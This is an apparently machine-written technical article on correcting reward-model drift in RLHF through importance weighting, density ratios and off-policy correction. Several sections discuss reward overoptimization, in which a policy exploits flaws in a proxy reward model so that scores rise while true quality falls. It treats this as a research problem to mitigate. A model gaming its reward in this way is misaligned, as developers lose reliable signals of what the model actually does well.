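# Importance-weighted and off-policy-corrected reward model training

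## Why does a reward model become less accurate as the policy is trained?

Importance-weighted reward model training is a technique used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for fitting a language model to people's judgments of its answers. RLHF depends on a reward model, a second model that gives a prompt and a response a single score. The reward model learns from comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses score higher. But the language model wrote the compared responses before this training, and its new responses resemble them less the longer training runs. Importance weighting is meant to correct for this change without new human judgments, by refitting the reward model to the old comparisons and giving more weight to those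 that resemble the current output. Researchers call data "off-policy" when a different version of the model produced it, so the technique is also called off-policy correction.

### The training pipeline

Researchers call the language model in training the *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The usual training recipe was developed at OpenAI. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) used it to train models to summarize Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) applied it to general instructions and named the result InstructGPT.

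Developers first train a pretrained model to imitate good answers that people have written to sample prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and InstructGPT's SFT dataset had about 13,000 training prompts. The SFT model then writes two or more responses to each prompt in another set (about 33,000 for InstructGPT), and hired labelers mark which they prefer. The SFT model is the *data-generating policy* here, and its output distribution determines which responses the labelers compare.

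Next the developers fit the reward model. They generally assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, under which every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$ and the difference between two rewards fixes the probability of each choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose two responses score 2 and 1. The difference is 1 and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would pick the higher-scoring response. A difference of 3 gives 95 in 100. Only differences matter, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 in 100. This is why Stiennon and colleagues could shift all their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

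Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average of this logistic loss small, where $y_w$ is the response that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other one:

$$\ell(x, y_w, y_l; \theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if the labeler chose the other. The plain average counts every comparison equally, while importance weighting counts some comparisons more than others.

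Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual choice was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can go. Stiennon and colleagues did not maximize the bare score. They subtracted a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

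Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_0$ the SFT model, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the current policy's responses is the *KL divergence* from $\pi_0$, which measures how far the policy has moved in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For example, suppose every response to a prompt is either brief or long. If the SFT model wrote brief ones 80% of the time and the trained policy writes them 30% of the time, the divergence is $0.3\ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7\ln(0.7/0.2) \approx 0.58$ nats. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty both to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer and to keep its outputs from straying too far from the responses in the reward model's training data.

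### Proxy reward and gold reward

The learned score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what people would actually prefer. To test when it stops being a good one, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model with varying amounts of optimization, then asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but harder optimization made them worse even though the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

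Human labels cost too much to trace that curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human labelers. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and held back the rest for testing. They then optimized the policy against a proxy alone and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the proxies are deliberately smaller than the gold model to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

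The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed too, then peaked and fell. This pattern is what *overoptimization* means. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that under reinforcement learning the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

with coefficients $a$ and $b$ that they fitted to each setup. (The form fails very close to $d = 0$.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, so the safe distance shrinks quickly as $b$ grows relative to $a$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$, so they tolerated more optimization. More comparisons helped as well, though with fewer than about 2,000 of them reward models of every size hardly beat chance. The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little: policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their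 gold peak at almost the same KL divergence.

A commercial case looks similar. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of Meta's social chat models. On prompts from user traffic, a reward model scored the twelfth version's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But in a week-long randomized test with real users, the twelfth version reduced engagement depth by 2.9% and barely changed engagement breadth. Engagement is not the same as preference, but the team wanted the reward to track it. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

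### Where the mismatch arises

The reward model is trained on responses from $\pi_0$ but then has to score responses from $\pi$. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can alternate between collecting comparisons and training the policy, but most of their own comparisons came from supervised policies. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that most reward models are still trained once and then used as fixed scorers. Accuracy on held-out comparisons does little to reveal errors on $\pi$'s responses, because the held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the method, notes that good prediction on one distribution of responses does not guarantee good prediction on the distribution that the optimized policy produces.

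Optimizing the policy creates inputs that are unfamiliar to the reward model, whereas many other predictors meet unfamiliar inputs because the world has changed. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this shift "decision-dependent". Gao and colleagues give an example in which the longer answer is always better among the training responses. The reward model then favors longer answers at every length, including lengths that no labeler read, and reinforcement learning moves the policy toward those lengths, where extra words no longer help.

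Under *covariate shift*, the inputs have a different distribution at use than in training, but the rule that assigns labels to them stays the same. In RLHF, the input is a prompt with two responses and the label is the person's choice. Training the policy changes which pairs turn up, but not which of two given responses a person would pick. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret overoptimization as covariate shift and illustrate it with a toy problem. It has one prompt, "responses" that are points in a square, a bumpy true reward, and a reward model with only four hidden units. At intervals, they drew pairs of points from the current policy and checked whether the reward model ranked them as the true reward did. Agreement was high at the start and dropped quickly as the policy moved, while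 the true reward first improved and then worsened. The argument applies only if the reward model cannot fit the true preferences everywhere, which is the case here because four hidden units cannot reproduce the whole reward surface.

The direct evidence for language models is harder to interpret. Nie and colleagues tested each of their reward models on later batches of comparisons. The one trained on data up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of that month's static chat comparisons, but on only 56–58% of those from the next three batches. On comparisons from live conversations, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, which is chance. The prompts and the time of year changed between batches along with the policy, so the drop can't be attributed to the policy alone. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tested shifts in prompts and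 responses separately and found that either reduced accuracy. When the responses shifted, the reward models were overconfident close to the training distribution and well calibrated far from it. The overconfidence is a problem because a policy that changes gradually passes through the nearby region first.

Distribution shift causes only part of the gap between proxy and gold reward. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Picking responses with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise that happened to raise the score, even if the distribution of responses never changes. If the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of gold reward on average. Gao and colleagues showed that this kind of noise slows the rise of the gold reward but cannot make it fall, so they expected shift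 to be the main cause of the fall. They inferred this from the shape of the curve and did not measure the effect of shift separately.

Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture in a course on RLHF, goes further and denies that overoptimization is a generalization problem at all. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out ones, whereas an overoptimized policy scores well on held-out prompts too, and the problem is what the score measures. This is right about the policy, but it doesn't explain why the score measures the wrong thing. A reward model that ranks $\pi_0$'s responses correctly and $\pi$'s responses wrongly has failed to generalize in the ordinary sense.

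A changing policy does not always ruin the reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a training run on tasks with an answer key, so all 25,600 sampled answers could be checked. The reward was an estimated probability of being correct. It did not inflate during training, and its average stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. Its calibration error (the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency) was 0.074 on the policy's changing answers, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. However, 100 steps is a short run, and correctness is an easier target than human taste.

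### Three ways to respond

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, should add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward if the coefficients stay constant and the distances add across rounds. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this remedy with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, small proxies and four rounds of 1,000 prompts each. After a single round, the gold score went negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. When they restarted the policy from the SFT model every round, later rounds avoided that collapse and the gap between proxy and gold narrowed, though improvements tapered off after the third round. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best,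 which may be because it provided more data. But training on the newest 1,000 prompts alone also beat the first round by a wide margin, so fresh comparisons seem to help in themselves. Wolf and colleagues used a model to label the comparisons, but a developer who wants human judgments must pay for them every round.

Another way to limit the damage is to keep the policy near the data with the KL penalty, which Lambert calls the main lever in practice. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a stronger penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence and had the same effect as stopping early, although they warned that this finding could depend on their settings. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found that policies free to move further earned more reward but produced less natural text, so a tight penalty prevents real gains as well as false ones.

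The remaining possibility is to keep the old comparisons and reweight them, which Ackermann and colleagues turned into a full training method. It needs no new labels, and it rests on a single identity. Let $q$ be the distribution that produced the data, $p$ the distribution of interest, and $\ell(z)$ the loss on an example $z$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\big[\ell(z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,\ell(z)\right]$$

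The average on the right multiplies each term by $q(z)$, which cancels the denominator and leaves the average on the left. The ratio $p(z)/q(z)$ is the *importance weight*.

In the earlier example, the SFT model wrote 80% brief responses and 20% long ones, while the current policy writes 30% brief and 70% long. For now, we treat each training example as a single response, although a real comparison contains two and its weight has to account for both. We also assume that the reward model's average loss is 0.2 on brief responses and 0.9 on long ones.

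| Kind of response | Share under the SFT model | Share under the current policy | Importance weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| Long | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.9 |

The unweighted average over the old data is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.34$, which makes the reward model look fairly good. The weighted average is $0.8 \times 0.375 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 3.5 \times 0.9 = 0.69$, which is the loss on the current policy's responses. Among 100 old examples, the 20 long ones carry 70% of the total weight. Minimizing the weighted average fits the reward model to the current policy's responses without collecting any of them.

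The identity holds only if $q$ gives some probability to everything $p$ can produce. If the SFT model had never written a long response, there would be no long responses to reweight. If it had written one in a hundred, that example would get a weight of 70, and the fit would depend mostly on one labeler's judgment.

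## What exactly shifts: prompts, responses or pairs?

The importance weight of a comparison has to account for the prompt, both responses and the label, so the weight of a single response is not enough.

### The weight of a comparison

Suppose the old data arose as follows. The developers drew a prompt $x$ from a distribution $\rho_0$, and the data-generating policy $\pi_0$ wrote two responses independently of each other. A labeler then made a choice $c$ according to a rule $h_0$, which gives the probability of each choice for that prompt and those responses. The probability of the example is the product

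$$q(x,y_1,y_0,c) = \rho_0(x)\,\pi_0(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_0\mid x)\,h_0(c\mid x,y_1,y_0)$$

The *target distribution* is the one on which the reward model should be accurate. For now, let it contain pairs that the current policy $\pi$ writes, with prompts from $\rho$ and labels from a rule $h$. Dividing the target probability by the old one gives

$$w = \frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_0(x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_0\mid x)} \cdot \frac{h(c\mid x,y_1,y_0)}{h_0(c\mid x,y_1,y_0)}$$

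The first fraction is the prompt ratio, and the next two are the response ratios. If people would judge any given pair as they did before, then $h = h_0$ and the last fraction equals 1. This is the covariate shift assumption, and the method depends on it because nobody can write down $h$. Ackermann and colleagues also keep the prompt distribution fixed, so the prompt ratio equals 1 too. This leaves the product of the two response ratios, called the *pair weight*.

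If response A to a prompt has a log-probability of −80 under the data-generating policy and −77 under the current one, its ratio is $e^{3} \approx 20.1$. If response B to the same prompt goes from −75 to −77, its ratio is $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. The pair weight is the product of the two ratios, $e^{3-2} \approx 2.7$, so the comparison counts for more than it would unweighted, even though B is about a seventh as probable as it was.

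This calculation doesn't use the label, so the weight is 2.7 whether the labeler preferred A or B. Weighting only the preferred response, or only the rejected one, would give 20.1 or 0.135, depending on which response the labeler preferred.

The log-probabilities are sums over all the tokens of a response because the labeler judged the response as a whole. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when people compare whole sequences of actions, data that cover each individual step well do not guarantee efficient learning, even if the true reward is defined step by step.

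*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) derives the same numerator from a thought experiment. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt drawn from the old dataset, and a pair is kept only if the dataset already contains a label for it. Over enough draws, each labeled pair appears with its old label in proportion to $\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_0\mid x)$. The pair weight still needs its denominator when the dataset was sampled from $\pi_0$, because the dataset then already contains more of the pairs that $\pi_0$ tended to write.

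### Prompt shift and response shift

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *prompt shift*, where the test prompts come from a different distribution, from *response shift*, where the prompts stay the same but the responses come from a different distribution. It tests each separately under controlled conditions. For prompt shift, Lin, Seto and colleagues trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of news articles that the same labelers had compared. For response shift, they kept the validation prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and generated new responses with a Llama 3 model before and after preference training. GPT-4 labeled these using the original dataset's protocol, so the labeling rule stayed nearly fixed. Ordinary reward models generalized better under both shifts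 than the implicit rewards from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Response shift seems to reduce reward model accuracy more than prompt shift does. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* translated English prompts and summaries into French, Spanish and German. The reward model ranked 72.3% of the English pairs correctly. Accuracy was 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. Translation is a much cruder change than reinforcement learning makes, so reinforcement learning may not produce drops of the same size.

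One reason to expect the asymmetry, though, is that both responses answer the same prompt, so anything the prompt adds equally to both scores cancels in the difference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) make this point in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* but argue that prompts rarely affect both scores equally. The best length for a summary isn't the best length for a story, so the prompt can change which of two responses is better. A developer who moves from summaries to stories therefore can't leave out the prompt ratio.

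Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also ran an experiment that kept the labelling rule fixed by computing the labels from a formula. The true reward was one quarter of a response's truthfulness score plus three quarters of its instruction-following score. They varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in the training data, then tested on examples where the correlation was negative. With a training correlation of 0.9, accuracy fell from 67.6% on new examples like those in training to 57.8% on the negatively correlated ones, a loss of about ten points due purely to the change in examples. With no correlation in training, it fell from 69.3% to 64.5%.

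### When the simple product is wrong

The denominator has to describe how the pairs entered the dataset. The product of two response ratios assumes that $\pi_0$ generated both responses independently and that every pair was kept, but common practices violate both assumptions.

One such practice is to select the pairs. In some of the training runs in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre generated six responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and paired the best with the worst. Selection changes the probability of a response. *BOND* (2024), which trains a policy to imitate best-of-$N$ sampling, derives the exact probability that a response comes out best. If we ignore ties, it is $N\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,F(y)^{N-1}$, where $F(y)$ is the share of $\pi_0$'s responses to the prompt that score lower than $y$.

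The same counting works for a best-and-worst pair. Any of the $N$ draws can be the best and any of the other $N-1$ the worst, and the remaining $N-2$ have to fall between them:

$$q(y_w,y_l\mid x) = N(N-1)\,\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)\,\big[F(y_w)-F(y_l)\big]^{N-2}$$

With six samples, the bracket has an exponent of 4. Relative to random pairing, selection makes a pair from the 95th and 5th percentiles more likely than a pair from the 60th and 40th by a factor of $(0.9/0.2)^4 \approx 410$. The simple product omits the bracket, so the reweighted data would still contain far too many easy comparisons. If the target is a random pair from the current policy, the weight must also correct for the bracket. If the target is a best-and-worst pair from the current policy, the numerator has its own bracket, computed from that policy's responses, and the two generally don't cancel.

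The product also fails when several models wrote the responses. Zhou and colleagues trained on 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs that came from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, not from their own SFT model. The denominator for each response should then be its probability under the model that wrote it. Suppose a stronger model wrote response A and gave it a log-probability of −70. The correct ratio is $e^{-7} \approx 0.0009$, but using the SFT model's probability gives 20.1. Ackermann and colleagues list as a limitation that their method needs the data-generating policy's density for every training example.

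Filtering causes a similar problem. If developers keep 90% of the pairs in which the responses clearly differ but only 30% of the near ties, the weight of each remaining near tie, relative to the clear cases, should be three times what the simple product gives. Dividing each example's weight by the probability of keeping it corrects this, if that probability is known and never zero.

Filtering on prompts alone changes only the prompt ratio. But if developers filter prompts after sampling, for example by dropping every prompt for which $\pi_0$ gave two similar answers, the surviving prompts depend on the sampled responses, and the two responses to a surviving prompt are no longer independent draws. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a related effect during policy training, where filtering a reward model's verdicts changes which sampled pairs reach the update.

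Labels can also be missing. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats the prompt as the context, the response pair as the treatment and the label as the outcome, as in a medical study. It warns that hidden influences on both treatment and outcome are especially troublesome when responses or annotations are missing for reasons related to their content. For example, labelers might skip the comparisons they find hard.

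### When the labelling rule changes

Suppose the old labelers would prefer A to B 80% of the time, while the people whose preferences matter now would do so only 50% of the time. The label ratio is then $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ if A won and $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ if B won. Multiplying the earlier comparison's weight of 2.7 by this ratio gives a correct weight of 1.7 if A won and 6.8 if B won. The label ratio can't be computed from the two policies' log-probabilities.

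Replacing hurried annotators with careful ones changes the label probabilities even if everyone agrees about which response is better. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the standard preference model assumes that all annotators share one rule. A common extension multiplies the reward difference by a number $\beta$ that represents each annotator's reliability. With a reward difference of 1, an annotator with $\beta = 1$ picks the better response 73% of the time, and one with $\beta = 3$ picks it 95% of the time.

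Annotators can also disagree about which response is better. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes two people who like their coffee at different temperatures. A model fitted to their pooled choices, without a record of who chose what, learns to serve lukewarm coffee that neither enjoys. Similarly, some annotators may prefer short sentences and others long ones when the outputs are equally fluent. If the share who prefer long sentences grows from 30% to 60%, the pooled preference changes even though no individual's preference has. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) cites differences between regions and demographic groups, and changes in culture over time. Its method trains the policy to tolerate a range of preference distributions instead of estimating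 a label ratio.

Sometimes a prompt shift also brings a labelling shift, because many services ask users to judge the answers to their own questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about more specialized topics than other users and are also more likely to prefer detailed, technical answers. If the experts leave, both the prompts and the labelling rule change.

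They simulated an extreme version with HH-RLHF, a public dataset with one set of comparisons about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. They added synthetic labels that judged each set by the other set's standard. When the type of prompt always matched the labeler's objective in the training data, all three of their reward models scored just below 55% on mismatched cases, close to chance, even though the models received the objective as an input. Accuracy rose as they mixed more mismatched examples into training. Importance weighting could not have produced that gain from the fully matched data, because there were no mismatched examples to weight.

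A shift towards longer or more persuasive responses doesn't necessarily change the labelling rule, meaning how labelers choose between two responses to a prompt. If labelers already read short answers closely, skimmed long ones and trusted a confident tone in the old data, the rule is the same and the weights are statistically valid. But as the policy's answers get longer, the weights give more influence to comparisons that labelers skimmed, and the reward model fits those judgments more closely than the developer would like.

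The rule does change if labelers react to something outside the pair. After weeks of reading one policy's long, confident answers, they might start to discount length and tone. They would then label an old comparison of two such answers differently. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also note that people may systematically value the response on the left more highly, in which case a new interface could change the labels even if the text stayed the same.

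### Accuracy on which pairs?

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's responses means little unless we say what those responses are compared with.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts the average reward of a fixed reference distribution, because its uncertainty concerns the preference between two trajectories and not the reward of one. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) defines coverage with a ratio that depends on a baseline policy as well as the target policy. The numerator is the average error in reward differences between the target policy's responses and the baseline's, and the denominator is the root-mean-square error in reward differences on the dataset's own pairs. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all the reward functions considered,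 or zero if that value is negative. If the baseline is $\pi_0$, the numerator covers pairs of one new and one old response, while Ackermann and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs in which the current policy wrote both responses.

The comparison of A and B has a weight of 1 if the target is old-against-old pairs and 2.7 if it is new-against-new pairs. For old-against-new pairs, either response could be the new one, so the weight is the average of the two ratios, about 10.1.

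The earlier example of brief and long responses shows how this affects a whole dataset. Long responses make up 20% of the SFT model's output and 70% of the current policy's. Each table cell gives the share of that type of pair in the target distribution, followed by its weight.

| Kind of pair | Old against old | Old against new | New against new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two brief | 64% (1) | 24% (0.375) | 9% (0.14) |
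| One of each | 32% (1) | 62% (1.94) | 42% (1.31) |
| Two long | 4% (1) | 14% (3.5) | 49% (12.25) |

A reward model might rank 90% of pairs correctly when at least one response is brief but guess when both are long. Its accuracy could then be 88% on old-against-old pairs, 84% on old-against-new pairs and 70% on new-against-new pairs. Conversely, a reward model that gives every long response three undeserved points can still rank long responses perfectly against each other while overrating them against brief ones.

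The right choice of target depends on how the developer will use the scores. Held-out comparisons normally measure accuracy on pairs of old responses. Judging whether the current policy has improved on the SFT model requires comparing new responses with old ones. Reinforcement learning mostly favors responses that score above the current policy's average for the prompt, so the next update depends on differences between new responses. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* adds that where a proxy disagrees with the gold evaluator matters as well as how often, because different pairs contribute differently to the gradient.

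Whatever the target, the dataset has to contain the relevant pairs, and having the relevant responses isn't always enough. Suppose developers only compared brief responses with brief ones and long responses with long ones. The dataset would include plenty of both kinds, but no comparison between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the general problem using a graph in which each comparison links two items, and the accuracy of the estimated scores depends on how well connected the graph is. In this example, the graph has two disconnected parts, so the reward model would have to extrapolate the difference between them from features that brief and long responses share.

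## How can the density ratio be obtained for text?

The pair weight is the product of two response ratios, so a developer needs the density ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)$ for every stored response. Statisticians usually have to estimate density ratios because they have samples from the two distributions but no formula for either. A language model assigns a probability to any response, so a developer who still has both models can calculate the ratio directly.

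### Scoring stored responses

A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. To score a stored response, the developer feeds the model the prompt and the response together and records the probability of each token that actually comes next. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the response:

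$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a response has four tokens, with log-probabilities of −0.5, −2.0, −0.1 and −1.2 under the data-generating policy and −0.4, −0.9, −0.1 and −1.4 under the current policy. The sums are −3.8 and −2.8, so the difference is 1.0 and the ratio is $e^{1.0} \approx 2.7$.

The log-probabilities have to be subtracted before taking the exponential. A response of several hundred tokens can easily have a log-probability of −800, and double-precision arithmetic rounds $e^{-800}$ to zero. Dividing two such probabilities would therefore fail, while subtracting −800 from −797 gives 3, which can be exponentiated safely.

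Scoring takes less time than training. With about 278,000 pairs and a 1-billion-parameter policy, Ackermann and colleagues needed around 10 minutes on eight GPUs to compute the weights and 42 minutes to retrain the reward model. The old policy's log-probabilities never change, so a developer who saves them only has to run the current policy in later rounds.

### Why the exact ratio is rarely exact

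The calculation is correct only if each score equals the probability that the model would have produced the text. Several common practices make the two differ.

The density ratio depends on the sampling temperature. Developers often divide the model's raw scores for the next token, called logits, by the temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities. As *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out, any $T$ other than 1 defines a different distribution over whole responses. Suppose a model gives one token 80% and another 20% at every step. At a temperature of 0.7, these become about 88% and 12%. A response with 80 likely and 20 unlikely tokens is typical at temperature 1, but only about a twelfth as probable at 0.7. Ackermann and colleagues sampled their comparisons at 1.0 and the responses for reinforcement learning at 0.7. If the numerator uses the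 policy's ordinary probabilities, the weights correct toward temperature-1 responses, which differ somewhat from those the reward model will score. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) discuss the same mismatch in policy training in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*. Their remedy is to divide the logits by the sampling temperature when computing a response's probability as well.

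Many samplers also exclude improbable tokens. Top-k sampling allows only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling allows the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The sampler then rescales the allowed probabilities to sum to 1. Wang and colleagues show that a sampled token's ordinary probability, divided by its true sampling probability, equals the total ordinary probability of the allowed tokens. If that total is 97% at each of 100 steps, the sampler's probability of writing the response is $0.97^{-100} \approx 21$ times the response's ordinary probability. This factor varies between responses, so dividing all the weights by a constant can't remove it. Saved log-probabilities may not help either, because vLLM, a popular program for running language models, by default returns values from before the exclusion.

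Excluding tokens also creates gaps in the data. Ackermann and colleagues note that a language model ordinarily gives every response some probability. Under top-p sampling, a response containing even one excluded token has zero probability, so reweighting the sampled responses cannot make up for its absence.

How the ratio should be computed also depends on whether a response finished or hit the length limit. A finished response ends with a special end token, and its probability belongs in the sum. If the old policy would have stopped at that point half the time and the new one a tenth of the time, leaving out the end token makes the ratio five times too large. A response that hit the limit has no end token, so its sum should stop at the last token written. Ackermann and colleagues limited outputs to 106 tokens in their chatbot experiments, and in Wang and colleagues' runs on a 2-billion-parameter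 model, about 30% of responses reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

The ratio is harder to compute when the two models use different tokenizers. They may split the same sentence into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared token by token. The developer can still compute the log-probability of the whole text with each model's own tokenizer and subtract one from the other. This is an approximation, because each model could also have produced the same text through other token sequences, whose probabilities are left out. A policy trained from the SFT model normally keeps its tokenizer, but it's still safer to store the original tokens, since converting them to text and back can produce a different split.

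Two programs can also give different probabilities for the same token under the same model. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the software that generates responses with the software that trains the model. The average gap in log-probability was small, but for a few tokens it was close to 1.0, which is enough for one token to multiply a response's ratio by about 2.7. The gap arises partly because computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. The order can depend on how many responses the program handles at once.

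Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that large gaps are much more common in mixture-of-experts models. These send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny rounding error can change which ones. They also derived how the damage depends on confidence. Let $p$ be the training software's probability for a token and $\varepsilon$ the difference in log-odds between the two programs. The ratio of the two probabilities is then

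$$1 + (1-p)(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ratio is 1.006 for a token with $p = 0.99$ but 1.58 for one with $p = 0.1$, so most of the error comes from tokens the model was unsure about.

Small errors in the log-probabilities matter if they all have the same sign. Yu and colleagues give the resolution of their stored log-probabilities as 0.005. Over 1,000 tokens, random errors of that size would mostly cancel and change the ratio by around 17%, but a consistent bias of 0.005 would change it by a factor of about 150. It is probably safest to compute both policies' log-probabilities with the software that generates the responses, at the same precision.

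### When nobody can score the source

All of this assumes that the data-generating policy is available. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, observe that developers often train small models on comparisons of responses from larger proprietary systems, whose probabilities they can't access. The GPT-4 responses in UltraFeedback are an example. Human-written responses are even harder to handle, because a language model can score what a person wrote, but the score isn't the probability that the person would write it.

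When the models are available but there is no record of which one wrote each response, the denominator is the average of the models' probabilities for that response, weighted by how many responses each model contributed. If two models contributed equally and assign a response log-probabilities of −70 and −80, the average has a log-probability of about −70.7, so the model that assigns the higher probability largely determines the result.

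If the source is closed, the developer can train a stand-in model on the stored responses and use its probabilities. A stand-in that memorizes those responses will give them too high a probability and make the ratios too small, so it should score only responses it wasn't trained on. Ackermann and colleagues mention the cruder option of dropping the denominator and weighting by the current policy's probability alone. This is correct only if the source was equally likely to write every response, which isn't true of any useful language model. Barla and colleagues avoid the ratio by training several policies on separate parts of the data and favoring responses to which all of them give a reasonable probability.

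### Training a classifier

A developer who can't calculate the ratio can estimate it from two sets of examples. The source set is the stored responses. The target set is the current policy's responses to the same prompts, and it requires no human labels. A classifier then predicts which set a response came from, given the prompt and the response.

Suppose the two sets are the same size, and let $f$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the target set. Among many examples of exactly the same kind, the target's share is $p/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the target and source probabilities. A well-trained classifier learns this share, so

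$$\frac{p}{q} = \frac{f}{1-f}$$

A prediction of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, and a prediction of 0.9 gives 9. If the source set is five times as large as the target set, the developer also multiplies the ratio by 5, so a prediction of 0.9 gives 45.

To weight a comparison, the developer can use a classifier to estimate the density ratio for each response and multiply the two ratios, provided the source responses were sampled independently. If they weren't, for example because someone paired the best response with the worst, the classifier should be trained on whole pairs. It can then learn the effect of the selection without an explicit formula, as long as the target pairs are the kind the developer wants.

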